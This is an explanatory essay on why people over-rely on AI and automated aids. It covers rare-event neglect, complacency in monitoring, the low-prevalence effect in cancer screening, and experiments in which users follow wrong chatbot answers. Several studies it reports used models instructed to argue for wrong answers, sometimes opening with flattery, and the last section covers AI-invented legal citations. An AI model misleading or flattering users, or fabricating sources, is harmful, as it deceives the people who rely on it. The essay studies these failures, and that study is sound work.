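A user may neglect a rare failure without thinking it unlikely, so the gap between description and experience need not reflect a low estimate of the failure's probability. Barron and Yechiam found in 2009 that people can overestimate a rare event's probability and, in the same experiment, choose as if it were less likely than it was. *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (Szollosi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) describes their task. Participants chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 3 points and a 15% chance of losing 20, which is the same loss on average. They strongly preferred the gamble, yet when asked how likely the loss was, they estimated around 25% on average. At that probability, the gamble would have lost them an average of 5 points per choice, and they should have avoided it.

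People may also say that they distrust AI and then use its answers unchecked. Similarly, Skitka's flight-simulator students usually followed a computer aid that they underrated. If stated beliefs and choices can differ this much, we can learn little about how often users check chatbots' answers from a survey in which they say that chatbots are often wrong.

Szollosi and colleagues repeated the task in three experiments with 412 people and found the same pattern, but they interpret it differently. They think most participants believed they could predict when the loss would come, although the sequence was random. Someone with that belief can sensibly gamble whenever a loss seems unlikely, even if they think losses are fairly common. Participants paid only for the accuracy of their estimates gave figures closer to the true 15%, which suggests that people can estimate such a risk better when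 they have a reason to.

By this account, a user might sincerely believe that AI is often wrong and still think today's answer is fine. They would check answers that seemed suspicious, which doesn't help if wrong answers look like right ones. Other people who distrust an assistant may have no check worth doing. None of these experiments involved advice from a modern AI system. A 15% risk is also 1,500 times the medicines assistant's error rate.

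### Can people learn which assistants to trust?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn from experience with actual chatbots. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, which were hard enough that students got only about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

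The table shows how often people switched in the fifth conversation with an AI adviser.

| Experiment and final question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: a question the participant felt unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: a question the participant felt unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
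| 3: the correct answer the participant felt surest of | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: the correct answer the participant felt surest of | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: a question the participant felt fairly sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

Participants relied less on advisers with bad records when they learned the correct answer after each conversation, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't learn it. The gap between 48% and 38% in the third experiment could be due to chance, so it isn't evidence that people prefer bad advisers. Still, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four talked nearly half of the participants out of a correct answer they had been, on average, 95% confident in.

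In the third experiment, the adviser's final answer was always wrong, so the 67% figure means that two-thirds of the people who had learned that their adviser was right four times in a row then gave up a correct answer for a false one. This is the closest the study comes to a system that nearly always works. Among people whose adviser had been right every time until then, 67% of those who received feedback accepted its one error, compared with 38% of those who did not, although these groups had at most 61 people each. Feedback helped people resist a bad adviser, but it may also have made them more vulnerable to a good adviser's rare mistake. Following the adviser was still reasonable, because it had just corrected them twice on questions where they had been confident and wrong.

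Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the AI from the start and relied on it less only after receiving evidence of errors. The researchers had expected people to distrust the AI at first and come to rely on it as it proved reliable. In the fourth experiment, which also used human advisers, participants who disagreed with the AI in the first conversation switched to its answer 83% of the time, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After four correct answers, the figure for the AI was 90%, which was not a significant rise. A separate exploratory comparison found an increase from 74% to 90%. In this study, at least, people did not need to see a run of successes to rely on the AI, though seeing one may have increased their reliance.

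Participants sometimes noticed that something was wrong and followed the adviser anyway. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its final answer 61% of the time. In the third, participants without feedback were much less likely to accept false answers than true ones in the early conversations, but they did not become warier of the adviser that had given the false answers. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

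Participants who rated themselves experts in a subject resisted no better than others, but people who enjoy effortful thinking did slightly better. Advisers were more successful when they opened with flattery, one of many cues unrelated to whether an answer is true.

The participants had no money at stake, most were students at one American university, and everything took place in a single session of five short conversations. The study also used a model instructed to mislead people, whereas most AI errors are accidental. But the central result applies even more strongly to rare failures. If people cannot tell an adviser that is always wrong from one that is always right without being given the answers, they will not notice a system that is wrong once in 10,000 times without them either, and users of the medicines assistant are not given the answers.

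### Reading a streak

People's expectations after a series of successes also depend on what they think caused it. After a run of reds at roulette, many gamblers believe black is due, which psychologists call the gambler's fallacy. When a basketball player scores several times in a row, spectators tend to expect another basket. If users thought of AI failures the way these gamblers think of roulette, a long run of good answers would make them more careful, because a failure would seem overdue.

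Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, tested this with 900 people online and analysed the responses of 810. Every participant saw the same 24 sequences of eight successes and failures, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. One group believed the sequences came from an AI model predicting share prices, another from a person doing the same, and a third from dice rolls.

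In all three groups, participants counted on success more often after mostly successful sequences than after mirror-image sequences of mostly failures, by 61 percentage points for human predictions, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. A simple test found no clear difference between the AI and human results, although a regression found a somewhat stronger reaction to human records. Participants were less willing to count on another success from the dice when the successes came late in a sequence, as the gambler's fallacy predicts. The timing made little difference for AI and human predictions.

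People therefore seem to treat an AI's successes as a sign of skill, much as they do a person's. This is often sensible, but eight outcomes is a small sample. Someone predicting share prices by tossing a coin would get at least six out of eight right about 14% of the time. The results also suggest that a long run without failures will not by itself make users much more cautious about an AI system.

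Herold and colleagues then told participants how well they had guessed and let them choose an AI or a human for one last sequence. Poor results discouraged people from choosing AI no more than they discouraged people from choosing human forecasters. Of those who had seen only dice, about 80% chose the AI, which fits the finding that reliance on AI begins high. However, the sequences contained many visible failures. Nobody has shown that people react the same way to thousands of successes and one failure that they may never see.

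### Calibration debt

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that over-reliance grows with use. They call the widening gap between how much people rely on a system and how much independent evidence would justify "calibration debt". In their account, each satisfactory use encourages people to rely on the system a little more and verify a little less, while severe failures are too rare to correct them. The gap may first become visible in a case with serious consequences.

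This is an argument rather than a finding. Kasneci and Kasneci present their article as a perspective, and their graph of reliance rising above its justified level is a sketch not based on data. The argument's claim about correction is well supported by the rule of three and by the experiments in which people without feedback failed to learn. The evidence that reliance keeps growing is more mixed. Erev's participants moved towards the risky option as harmless outcomes accumulated, but Jones and colleagues, who studied AI assistants directly, found that people relied on them heavily from the first conversation and that successes added little.

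Much of the debt may therefore be present on the first day. Five conversations in one sitting cannot show whether users stop opening the sources or phoning the pharmacist over several months. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same users for that long and record how often they check and how often the system is wrong. If the system improved during the study, less checking might be justified, and the debt could shrink even as reliance grew.

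## Why do people who are watching still miss the failure?

People who keep checking an AI system can still miss its failures, for two separate reasons. First, they look less often at a machine that has been working well, so they may be looking elsewhere when it fails. Research on complacency, which grew out of aviation, covers this drop in checking. Second, when failures are rare, people are more likely to judge one to be normal even when it is in front of them. Research on the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, covers how people search and what they conclude from what they see.

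### Watching a machine that works

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulator for four 30-minute sessions, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share of malfunctions it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

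After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than participants whose automation varied in reliability. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review by Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017), reports that people who monitored by hand caught over 70% of malfunctions, and that the rate fell substantially when automation took over the monitoring while they did the other two tasks. When participants only had to watch the automation, they caught its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people with other work weren't looking for them.

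The constant condition included automation that was consistently poor, so this experiment is better evidence about predictable systems than about nearly perfect ones. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to testing a nearly perfect system, because its automation failed only once. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple watching task. The group with three tasks was worse at catching the failure than people who monitored the engines under manual control, and more of the group caught it in the first ten minutes of the half-hour than in the last ten. The simple watching task produced the same decline, but the group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. People may lose attention both when they have too much to do and when they have too little.

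Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran two studies of how well people monitor automation as its reliability approaches realistic levels and they gain experience with it. Bailey (2004) had described both studies in a dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching an automated display for failures. Realistic reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and with highly reliable systems their monitoring kept getting worse as they gained experience. In the second study, participants had a single failure to find over three sessions. People who reported more trust in automation monitored less well, and demanding displays impaired everyone's monitoring.

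Later work with nearly perfect systems has found much the same. Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, asked 73 people to supervise three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made two mistakes. Only 34% of participants noticed when it missed a target, while 67% noticed when it raised a false alarm. As with Skitka's errors of omission, the miss gave the supervisor no alert to check. Participants who caught the failures trusted the system less afterwards, while those who overlooked them trusted it more because, as far as they knew, it had kept working.

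These results complicate the checking rule, which treated the detection probability d as fixed. If d falls when the failure rate p falls, improving the system achieves less than it appears to. If a developer halves the failure rate, but the people watching relax and catch 80% of failures instead of 90%, as many failures get through as before. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this the "automation conundrum": the more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice what matters and intervene effectively.

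### Does it make sense to look less?

Moray and Inagaki object that a missed failure proves nothing without a standard for how much monitoring is enough, and their objection applies to all of these experiments. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to supply that standard for a flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In the model, the best way to divide attention does not depend on how reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that carried a higher penalty for at least part of the experiment.

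That supports the charge of complacency, but I would expect the answer to depend heavily on the costs in the model.

 

Under the checking rule, each check is worth less as failures become rarer. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that some theorists consider it adaptive for people to monitor based on how valuable the information is and how hard it is to get.

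When people monitor automation less, at least some of the attention they save seems to go to thoughts unrelated to the job, although the defence of monitoring less also assumes that they put it to good use. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) tested automation that handled conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. It reduced participants' workload, but they did no better at the tasks they still performed by hand, and they felt less engaged. Gouraud and colleagues describe a simulator study by Casner and Schooler in which pilots with more automation, and no need to interact with it, were more inclined to think about unrelated matters than to plan the flight ahead.

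People can still direct their attention when they know where to expect trouble. In a study by Bowden and colleagues, the automation failed only once, and participants were better at detecting the failure when their instructions had led them to expect low reliability at that moment.

Most of these experiments used volunteers with little training, and researchers still dispute how well the results apply to professionals. But professionals miss failures too. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew were focused on a red light in the cockpit and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the plane was slowly descending.

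### Looking straight at a rare target

Making people look would not solve the whole problem, because people can miss more targets when targets are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In such experiments the image usually stays on the screen until the viewer decides, so the target doesn't disappear during a lapse of attention.

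*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) reviews similar experiments in which people looked for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. When tools were rare, people missed more of them but also raised fewer false alarms. When tools were very common, the pattern reversed. This suggests that people require more evidence before reporting a target when targets are rare, and less when they are common. Wolfe considers this an important part of the effect but not all of it. People also tend to stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third cause, that people get used to pressing the "no target" key and press it by mistake.

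The effect does not hold for everyone. In *Hip fracture or not*, specialists reading X-rays became more reluctant to report fractures when fractures were rare, but medical practitioners from other fields became more willing. Nearly all the research concerns images. It is reasonable to expect a similar effect when people check an AI's written answers for rare errors, but these experiments do not test that.

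### How much evidence should a viewer require?

Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, provides the standard for judging such a shift. The likelihood ratio is the probability of what the viewer sees if a target is present, divided by its probability if the target is absent. The viewer should report a target when this ratio exceeds a threshold called the criterion, β.

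To find the best criterion, compare the expected cost of staying silent with that of raising the alarm. Let p be the share of cases that contain a target. Silence is costly if there is a target, and an alarm is costly if there isn't. Reporting is the better choice when

p × (probability of this evidence if a target is present) × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (probability of this evidence if no target is present) × (cost of a false alarm).

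Rearranging gives a threshold for the likelihood ratio:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

A β of 1 is neutral because the viewer chooses whichever possibility makes the evidence more likely. If half the cases contain a target and both errors are equally bad, β is 1. If one case in 1,000 contains a target, (1 − p)/p is 999, so the criterion stays neutral only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

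The table shows what this means for a fairly skilled viewer, who with a neutral criterion would correctly classify about 93% of cases with a target and about 93% of cases without one. It assumes that one case in 1,000 contains a target and that the strength of the evidence is normally distributed for each kind of case.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Best β | Targets missed | False alarms among cases with no target |
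| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 999 | 79% | 0.007% |
| 10 times | 100 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 100 times | 10 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 999 times | 1 | 7% | 7% |

A perfectly rational viewer who considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm will still miss half the targets. The viewer could catch more, but the additional false alarms would outweigh the benefit.

In the medicines example, missing a wrong "safe" answer costs $100,000 on average and a false warning costs $400. If one answer in 10,000 is wrong, the best β is about 40. To minimise total costs, a pharmacist should warn the patient only when the evidence is at least 40 times more likely if the answer is wrong than if it is right, even though a miss costs 250 times as much as a false warning.

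### Cancers hidden in a normal day's work

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether rarity affects experts doing their real jobs. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, all under fictitious names and records, into the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising an inserted case. The extra cancers raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, so cancer remained rare.

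Each inserted case went to only one radiologist. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists each read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. Half the cases in that session had cancer.

| | Normal clinical work | Laboratory session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

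The difference in missed cancers was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Clinical readers missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found seven of these, and at least one of them found each of the other eight, so all 15 could be seen.

The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the laboratory, radiologists knew that they were in a study and that their decisions would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful there. But people may also try harder when they know they are being tested, and radiologists in the clinic may have had interruptions that those in the laboratory did not. A better-controlled comparison was impractical because filling a real clinic's workload with cancers would have alerted the radiologists, and a laboratory test in which cancers were as rare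 as in the clinic would have needed thousands of normal images.

Wolfe suggests that rarity could account for perhaps half of the errors in screening, but this is a rough extrapolation from one hospital and 50 fairly subtle cancers. The evidence that rarity increases errors is stronger, since researchers have found similar effects in people who read cervical cancer tests and in newly trained airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes a similar effect in drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

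### Do people allow enough for severity?

If people adjusted fully for rarity but hardly at all for the consequences of a miss, they would miss far too many dangerous failures. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* varied both how often targets appeared and how much reward they carried. When the two conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect on performance. People did take the stakes into account, since they found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards were unequal than when they were equal. But points or small payments in a laboratory are a weak stand-in for a death, and under the formula, only very large differences in consequences offset extreme rarity.

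The mammogram study points to a different conclusion. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, the radiologists' error rates imply a β of about 0.6 in the laboratory and 1.2 in the clinic. If they had given the two errors the same relative weight in both settings, the drop from 50% to 1% prevalence should have multiplied β by 99, but it only doubled. At 1% prevalence, a β of 1.2 is right for someone who considers a missed cancer about 80 times as bad as a false alarm.

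So the radiologists can't have been neglecting severity altogether. Their criterion was too strict only if missing a cancer is worse than recalling 80 healthy women for more tests, which many people would say it is. These estimates are crude, because they pool 14 readers and the change in false alarms could be due to chance. The same error rates suggest that the readers were somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue in the clinic. A change of criterion alone would not explain that, but shorter or less thorough searches might. However, a laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that rarity did not change readers' overall ability to tell the two apart.

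### When the AI is also looking for something rare

Hospitals increasingly give radiologists a computer aid that also looks for cancer. In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) studied how the wording of the aid's message affects what people find. In four experiments, 152 people without medical expertise each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had added. The simulated aid was right on two-thirds of the images with cancer and two-thirds of those without. Participants knew that it was sometimes wrong but not how often.

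| Experiment | Message when the aid suspected cancer | Message when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "Cancer Present" | None |
| 2 | "Cancer Likely" | None |
| 3 | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| 4 | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Across the experiments, participants missed more cancers when the aid had not flagged them, and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a healthy image. The gap in missed cancers was larger when the aid commented on every image. An explicit all-clear may do more than silence to discourage searching.

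In the first experiment, participants missed the fewest cancers when the system used the message "Cancer Present" and gave no all-clear, with no detectable increase in false alarms. But "Cancer Present" also produced a larger gap than "Cancer Likely" between how often participants found flagged and unflagged cancers. Patterson and Kunar use that gap to measure over-reliance, so by their measure the more definite message increased over-reliance. The measure may mislead, because the gap can also shrink when people ignore correct flags. In the second experiment, participants missed more cancers with a flag than without one, which Patterson and Kunar cannot explain.

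None of the experiments included a group without the aid, so they don't show whether any version of it helped. Cancer was also about 30 times as common as in real screening. At real screening rates, the unflagged images would contain even fewer cancers, and people would have even less reason to search them.

The figures for a real product show how strong this can be. *ESR Essentials*, a guide to AI performance measures for radiologists, describes an approved program that looks for blood clots in the lungs. It catches 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. If 3% of patients have a clot, 10,000 scans divide up as follows:

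| | With a clot | Without a clot | Share with a clot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scans | 300 | 9,700 | 3% |
| Flagged by the program | 282 | 485 | 37% |
| Not flagged | 18 | 9,215 | 0.2% |

For over-reliance, the unflagged scans matter more than the false alarms that concern the guide, which make up 63% of the flags. A radiologist who reads the unflagged scans to catch the program's misses will find a clot in at most one scan in 513, compared with one in 33 before the program was introduced. If misses and false alarms are as serious as before, the best β for these scans is about 16 times as high, so even an ideal reader should now need more evidence to report a clot.

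Because 99.8% of the program's all-clears are correct, the reader also has good reason to spend the time on something else. To catch a miss, the reader has to look properly and then recognise the clot, so the two probabilities multiply. Someone who looks properly at half of the unflagged scans and recognises 70% of the clots in them will catch only 35% of the program's misses. A better program would miss fewer clots, but readers would probably look properly less often and recognise a smaller share of the clots it did miss.

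### Why more watchers may not help

Patterson and Kunar call double reading an effective method of finding cancer, and it is standard in Britain and most of Europe. If each reader misses 30% of cancers and their errors are unrelated, the two together should miss only 9%. But that calculation doesn't account for rarity, which affects both readers in the same way.

Suppose that 20% of targets are ones that every watcher will miss under the prevailing conditions, and that each watcher independently misses one in eight of the rest. With k watchers, the share that everybody misses is

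0.20 + 0.80 × (1/8)^k.

One watcher misses 30% and two miss about 21%, but adding more never brings the rate below 20%. The mammogram study gives some reason to worry about such shared errors. Seven of the cancers that readers missed in the clinic were visible to all six readers in the laboratory, so conditions in the clinic may have mattered more than the individual reader's skill. A second reader in the same clinic would work under the same conditions.

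Adding a second automated aid can also make people more likely to miss a failure if both aids fail together. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people different combinations of two aids for simulated air traffic control. One highlighted aircraft on conflicting courses, and the other resolved the conflicts itself. When the resolving aid failed but the highlighting still worked, people noticed the failure 23.6 seconds sooner than people who had only the resolving aid, and their miss rate was 8 percentage points lower. When both aids failed together, the miss rate was 15 percentage points higher than with the resolving aid alone. Participants seem to have relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look.

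When people check an AI's answers in sequence, the earlier checker can also make the later one more likely to miss errors. If a pharmacist catches nine in ten of the medicines assistant's errors, a doctor who reviews the approved answers will see one wrong answer in about 100,000, instead of one in 10,000. The doctor also knows that a competent person has already approved each answer. Judging the drugs before learning the pharmacist's verdict would remove the influence of that approval, but the errors would be just as rare.

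## How do people judge an answer they cannot check?

A person who asks a chatbot about a drug or a pension rule often has only the answer, and has to judge it by how it reads and by what they already half know. By contrast, when a radiologist misses a cancer, someone else could still find it in the image. Several recent experiments measured how people respond when an answer they cannot check is wrong. The researchers arranged for the AI to be wrong often, so the results do not measure how often real systems make errors.

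### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the main experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could open a ChatGPT window beside each problem. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

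Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which people hand a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but stay in charge.

The 79.8% covers only the problems on which people opened the chat, which they did about 53% of the time. They therefore consulted the AI and took its wrong answer on about 42% of all the problems where it was wrong. Some would have given the same answer anyway, since it was the one that comes to mind first, so accuracy is a better measure of the harm. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, including problems on which they did not consult it. They were also more confident than people working alone (77% against 65%), and their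 confidence did not detectably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

"Surrender" may be too strong a word for some of this behaviour. The experiment recorded people's answers, not their thinking, so a participant who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer. People who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, so at least some participants seem to have scrutinised it successfully.

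Participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. They could therefore tell the two apart to some extent, but this ability would be almost useless against rare failures. Someone who judged the medicines assistant equally well would reject about 3,600 correct answers for every wrong answer they rejected, and would probably stop rejecting answers long before they caught a wrong one.

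People who are unsure can also decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on that choice, with 3,132 people. The researchers chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, because the language model they used nearly always got them wrong. Some stronger models often got most of them right. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across the conditions with no money at stake, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9.

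The advice affected people even when they had not asked for it. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, refusals fell from 35% to 1%.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, following it cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But participants did not know it was usually wrong, and whether a choice is sensible depends on what the person could have known. Someone who believes that chatbots are generally right about films has a good reason to replace "I don't know" with a chatbot's answer. The drop in accuracy is more troubling, because it means that some people gave up correct answers they had or could have reached. Even that might be reasonable for someone with a poor memory for films.

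### Do higher stakes help?

If people followed the AI because they sincerely believed it, paying them for accuracy should change little. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this by offering ten cents for each right answer, taking away ten cents for each wrong one and paying nothing for "I don't know". The table shows the results of the experiment in which they reminded people of the money before every question. The last column is what remains after the other two columns.

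| Condition | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI, no money | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no money | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Under these payments, an answer is worth giving only if it is more likely right than wrong. Based on the table, the average person without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and the average person with AI would lose about 36 cents.

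The money made people somewhat more careful. They consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. The advice was the same in both conditions, so some of the reliance in the unpaid condition must have come from not trying very hard, as in the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues. In an earlier experiment, the researchers mentioned the money only once, at the start, and it made no detectable difference to how often people said they didn't know.

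Shaw and Nave got a larger effect by giving some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and telling them immediately whether they were right. Among people who consulted the AI, rejection of wrong answers rose from 20% to 42%, while acceptance of right ones rose from 88% to 92%. These participants therefore got better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, rather than just becoming more suspicious. The design cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and users of real assistants seldom learn immediately whether an answer was right.

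The reward also improved people's unaided reasoning. When no AI was available, accuracy was 42% without the reward and 64% with it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 31% without the reward and 46% with it. Wrong AI advice therefore lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points without the reward and 19 points with it. The difference between those two drops could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reward made wrong advice less damaging.

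High-stakes decisions often have to be made quickly. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, some people had only 30 seconds per problem. Under that limit, regular users of the AI solved 71% of problems when it was right and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 33% without it. People in a hurry gain a lot from a good assistant, and if theirs is almost always right, they would be foolish to give it up because they do worse when it is wrong.

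Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tried to create a sense of a life-or-death decision with a simulated drone strike. The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction that drone strikes cause. Participants then saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing either enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its mark. Participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian, hear a robot's opinion, decide again and choose whether to fire a missile. The robot described itself as fallible, but it actually agreed or disagreed at random.

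In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's summary of the research, reports that about two-thirds of participants changed their minds across both experiments. Participants' first identifications were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy after the robot disagreed was 53.8%.

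If the 72.1% also holds for the cases where the robot disagreed, those figures imply that participants gave up about 53% of their correct identifications and about 72% of their wrong ones. They had some sense of when they were wrong, but far too little to protect them from random advice. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident initially, averaging 49% compared with 66% for those who did not.

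The drone experiments had no comparison group with trivial stakes, so they cannot show whether grave stakes make people more careful, though they are sometimes taken as evidence against this effect. Participants told the researchers that they took the task seriously, but they knew that nobody would die. They also had nothing to examine once the marked image had gone, and trying harder to recall a picture seen for 650 milliseconds may not help. Motivation helps most when people can check the answer, for example by working through a reasoning problem.

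People may defer less to a machine on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants who received a robot's advice on an ethical dilemma often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none wrote of following it blindly. These findings come from written comments, though, and people who say they distrust a machine may still do what it recommends.

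### Fabricated citations in court

Invented legal citations, by contrast, are easy for almost anyone to check, yet lawyers keep submitting them. A lawyer can search a database for the name of a case to see whether it exists, and has strong reasons to do so, since the opposing side will probably look and the judge can impose penalties.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the count had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376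 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered.

People can have poor reasons for not checking an answer. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The lawyer had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never personally checked the citations. After the problem came to light, the lawyer filed two more documents with false citations. The judge entered a default judgment against the client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59.

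Suppose that looking up a citation takes two minutes and the lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour. Checking all 60 would have cost $800. Nearly a quarter of the citations were false, and looking up a nonexistent case almost always exposes it, so the checking rule clearly favors checking. The client had the most to lose from the default judgment but could not check the citations, like the patients of the clinic that didn't phone the pharmacist.

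Other filers may have had a better excuse for not checking. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the American cases involved people representing themselves. Some of them may not know that a chatbot can invent a case, so they assume the failure rate is close to zero and see no reason to check. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, looked at 114 American cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% of the firms were solo or small practices, where there may be no colleague to read a brief before it is filed.

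The database shows that some people skip the check even when it is easy and the penalty for an error is serious. It cannot show what share of people do so, because it contains only errors that a court noticed and wrote about, and nobody knows how many filers used AI, looked up every citation and removed the false ones.

Easy checks also miss some errors. LawDistrict classified 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. Looking up a case by name exposes an invented one, but Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) points out that misdescriptions come to light only when someone reads the opinion. In the Colorado dispute it discusses, one cited case had been decided the opposite way. Courts presumably miss more misdescriptions than other errors, so the true share may be higher than 26%.

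If better models invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, lawyers will find that nearly every citation they look up exists. This quick check will reassure them more, even though it will catch a smaller share of the errors. A fall in fabricated cases is good news, but it may partly reflect a shift towards errors that courts find harder to see. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports a legal scholar's similar warning that the risks of AI in litigation now extend beyond invented material.

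### What people use in place of a check

When people can't check an answer, or don't want to, they look for signs that it is good. A sign is useful only if it appears more often with right answers than with wrong ones. Most signs that chatbots give are weak by this standard.

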